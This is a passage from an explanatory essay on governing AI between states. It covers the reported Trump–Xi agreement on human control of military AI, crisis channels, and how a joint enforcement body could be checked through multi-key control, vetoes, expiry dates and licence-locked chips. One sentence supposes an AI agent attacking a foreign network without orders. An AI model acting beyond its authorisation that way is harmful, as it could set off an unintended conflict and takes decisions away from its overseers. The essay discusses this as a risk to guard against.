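- Trump said the two leaders had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, while China's account was that AI should stay "always under human control", according to Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*.
- US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

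Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that the agreement between Trump and Xi to keep humans in charge of military AI appeared in no written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how it would work. At the same summit, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, Euronews reported.

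The incident channel could prevent a war that starts by mistake, for example if an AI agent attacked a foreign network without orders. It would be less useful for threats and reassurances. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia. Fearon explains that German leaders largely dismissed such warnings because they knew Russia had a reason to bluff. A state's words are more believable when it gives something up to back them, for example by letting inspectors into a data centre.

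Human involvement in military decisions would be hard to verify, since an inspector cannot tell by examining a drone whether a person approves its targets. Human involvement also would not prevent domination, because a country could conquer others with a person approving every strike.

### Who would control the enforcer?

An organisation that could shut down every forbidden AI project in the world would be close to what Bostrom calls a singleton, and it might use that power to protect a project of its own. One way to avoid this is to let the organisation inspect but not punish. The International Atomic Energy Agency works like this, reporting violations and leaving governments to decide what to do. The agency is too weak to dominate anyone, but it was also unable to stop North Korea from developing nuclear weapons.

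A stronger organisation would need divided control. Suppose five governments each hold a digital key to a joint AI system, and each has an independent 10% chance of wanting to misuse it. If any one key is enough, the chance that somebody can misuse the system is 41%. If the system needs three keys, the chance falls to 0.9%. If it needs all five, the chance is 1 in 100,000, but each government has a veto. If each also had an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing a legitimate use, they would block 41% of legitimate uses.

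Three keys out of five is a good compromise in this example, but allied governments could go wrong together. Like an off switch, the keys work only while nobody can bypass them, so the members would also need to divide the data centres and staff.

Vetoes were one issue that divided the two sides in 1946. A veto spares a country from having to trust the majority, but it also lets the country protect itself from punishment. A possible solution is to require broad agreement for new powers or the use of force, but let inspections and agreed limits on compute continue automatically, so that a violator could not veto an inspection.

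Expiry dates would limit the damage from a badly designed organisation if its leaders respected them. Forethought wants a joint project's first rules to last for a fixed number of years, partly because people could design better ones later with AI's help. Intelsat's members replaced their interim agreement, and the United States gave up its majority, but it still needed its partners' ground stations at the time. The leaders of an AI project might no longer need anyone else when their mandate ended, and could refuse to give up control.

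An expiry date is more credible if the organisation's power runs out unless others renew it. Engineers could design AI chips that stop working without a fresh licence from several governments every few months. Leaders who refused to step down would have to break the chips' security or make new chips without the lock. A new chip factory takes years to build with today's technology, but a superintelligent system might find a faster way. The licences would therefore have to begin before any member had such a system.
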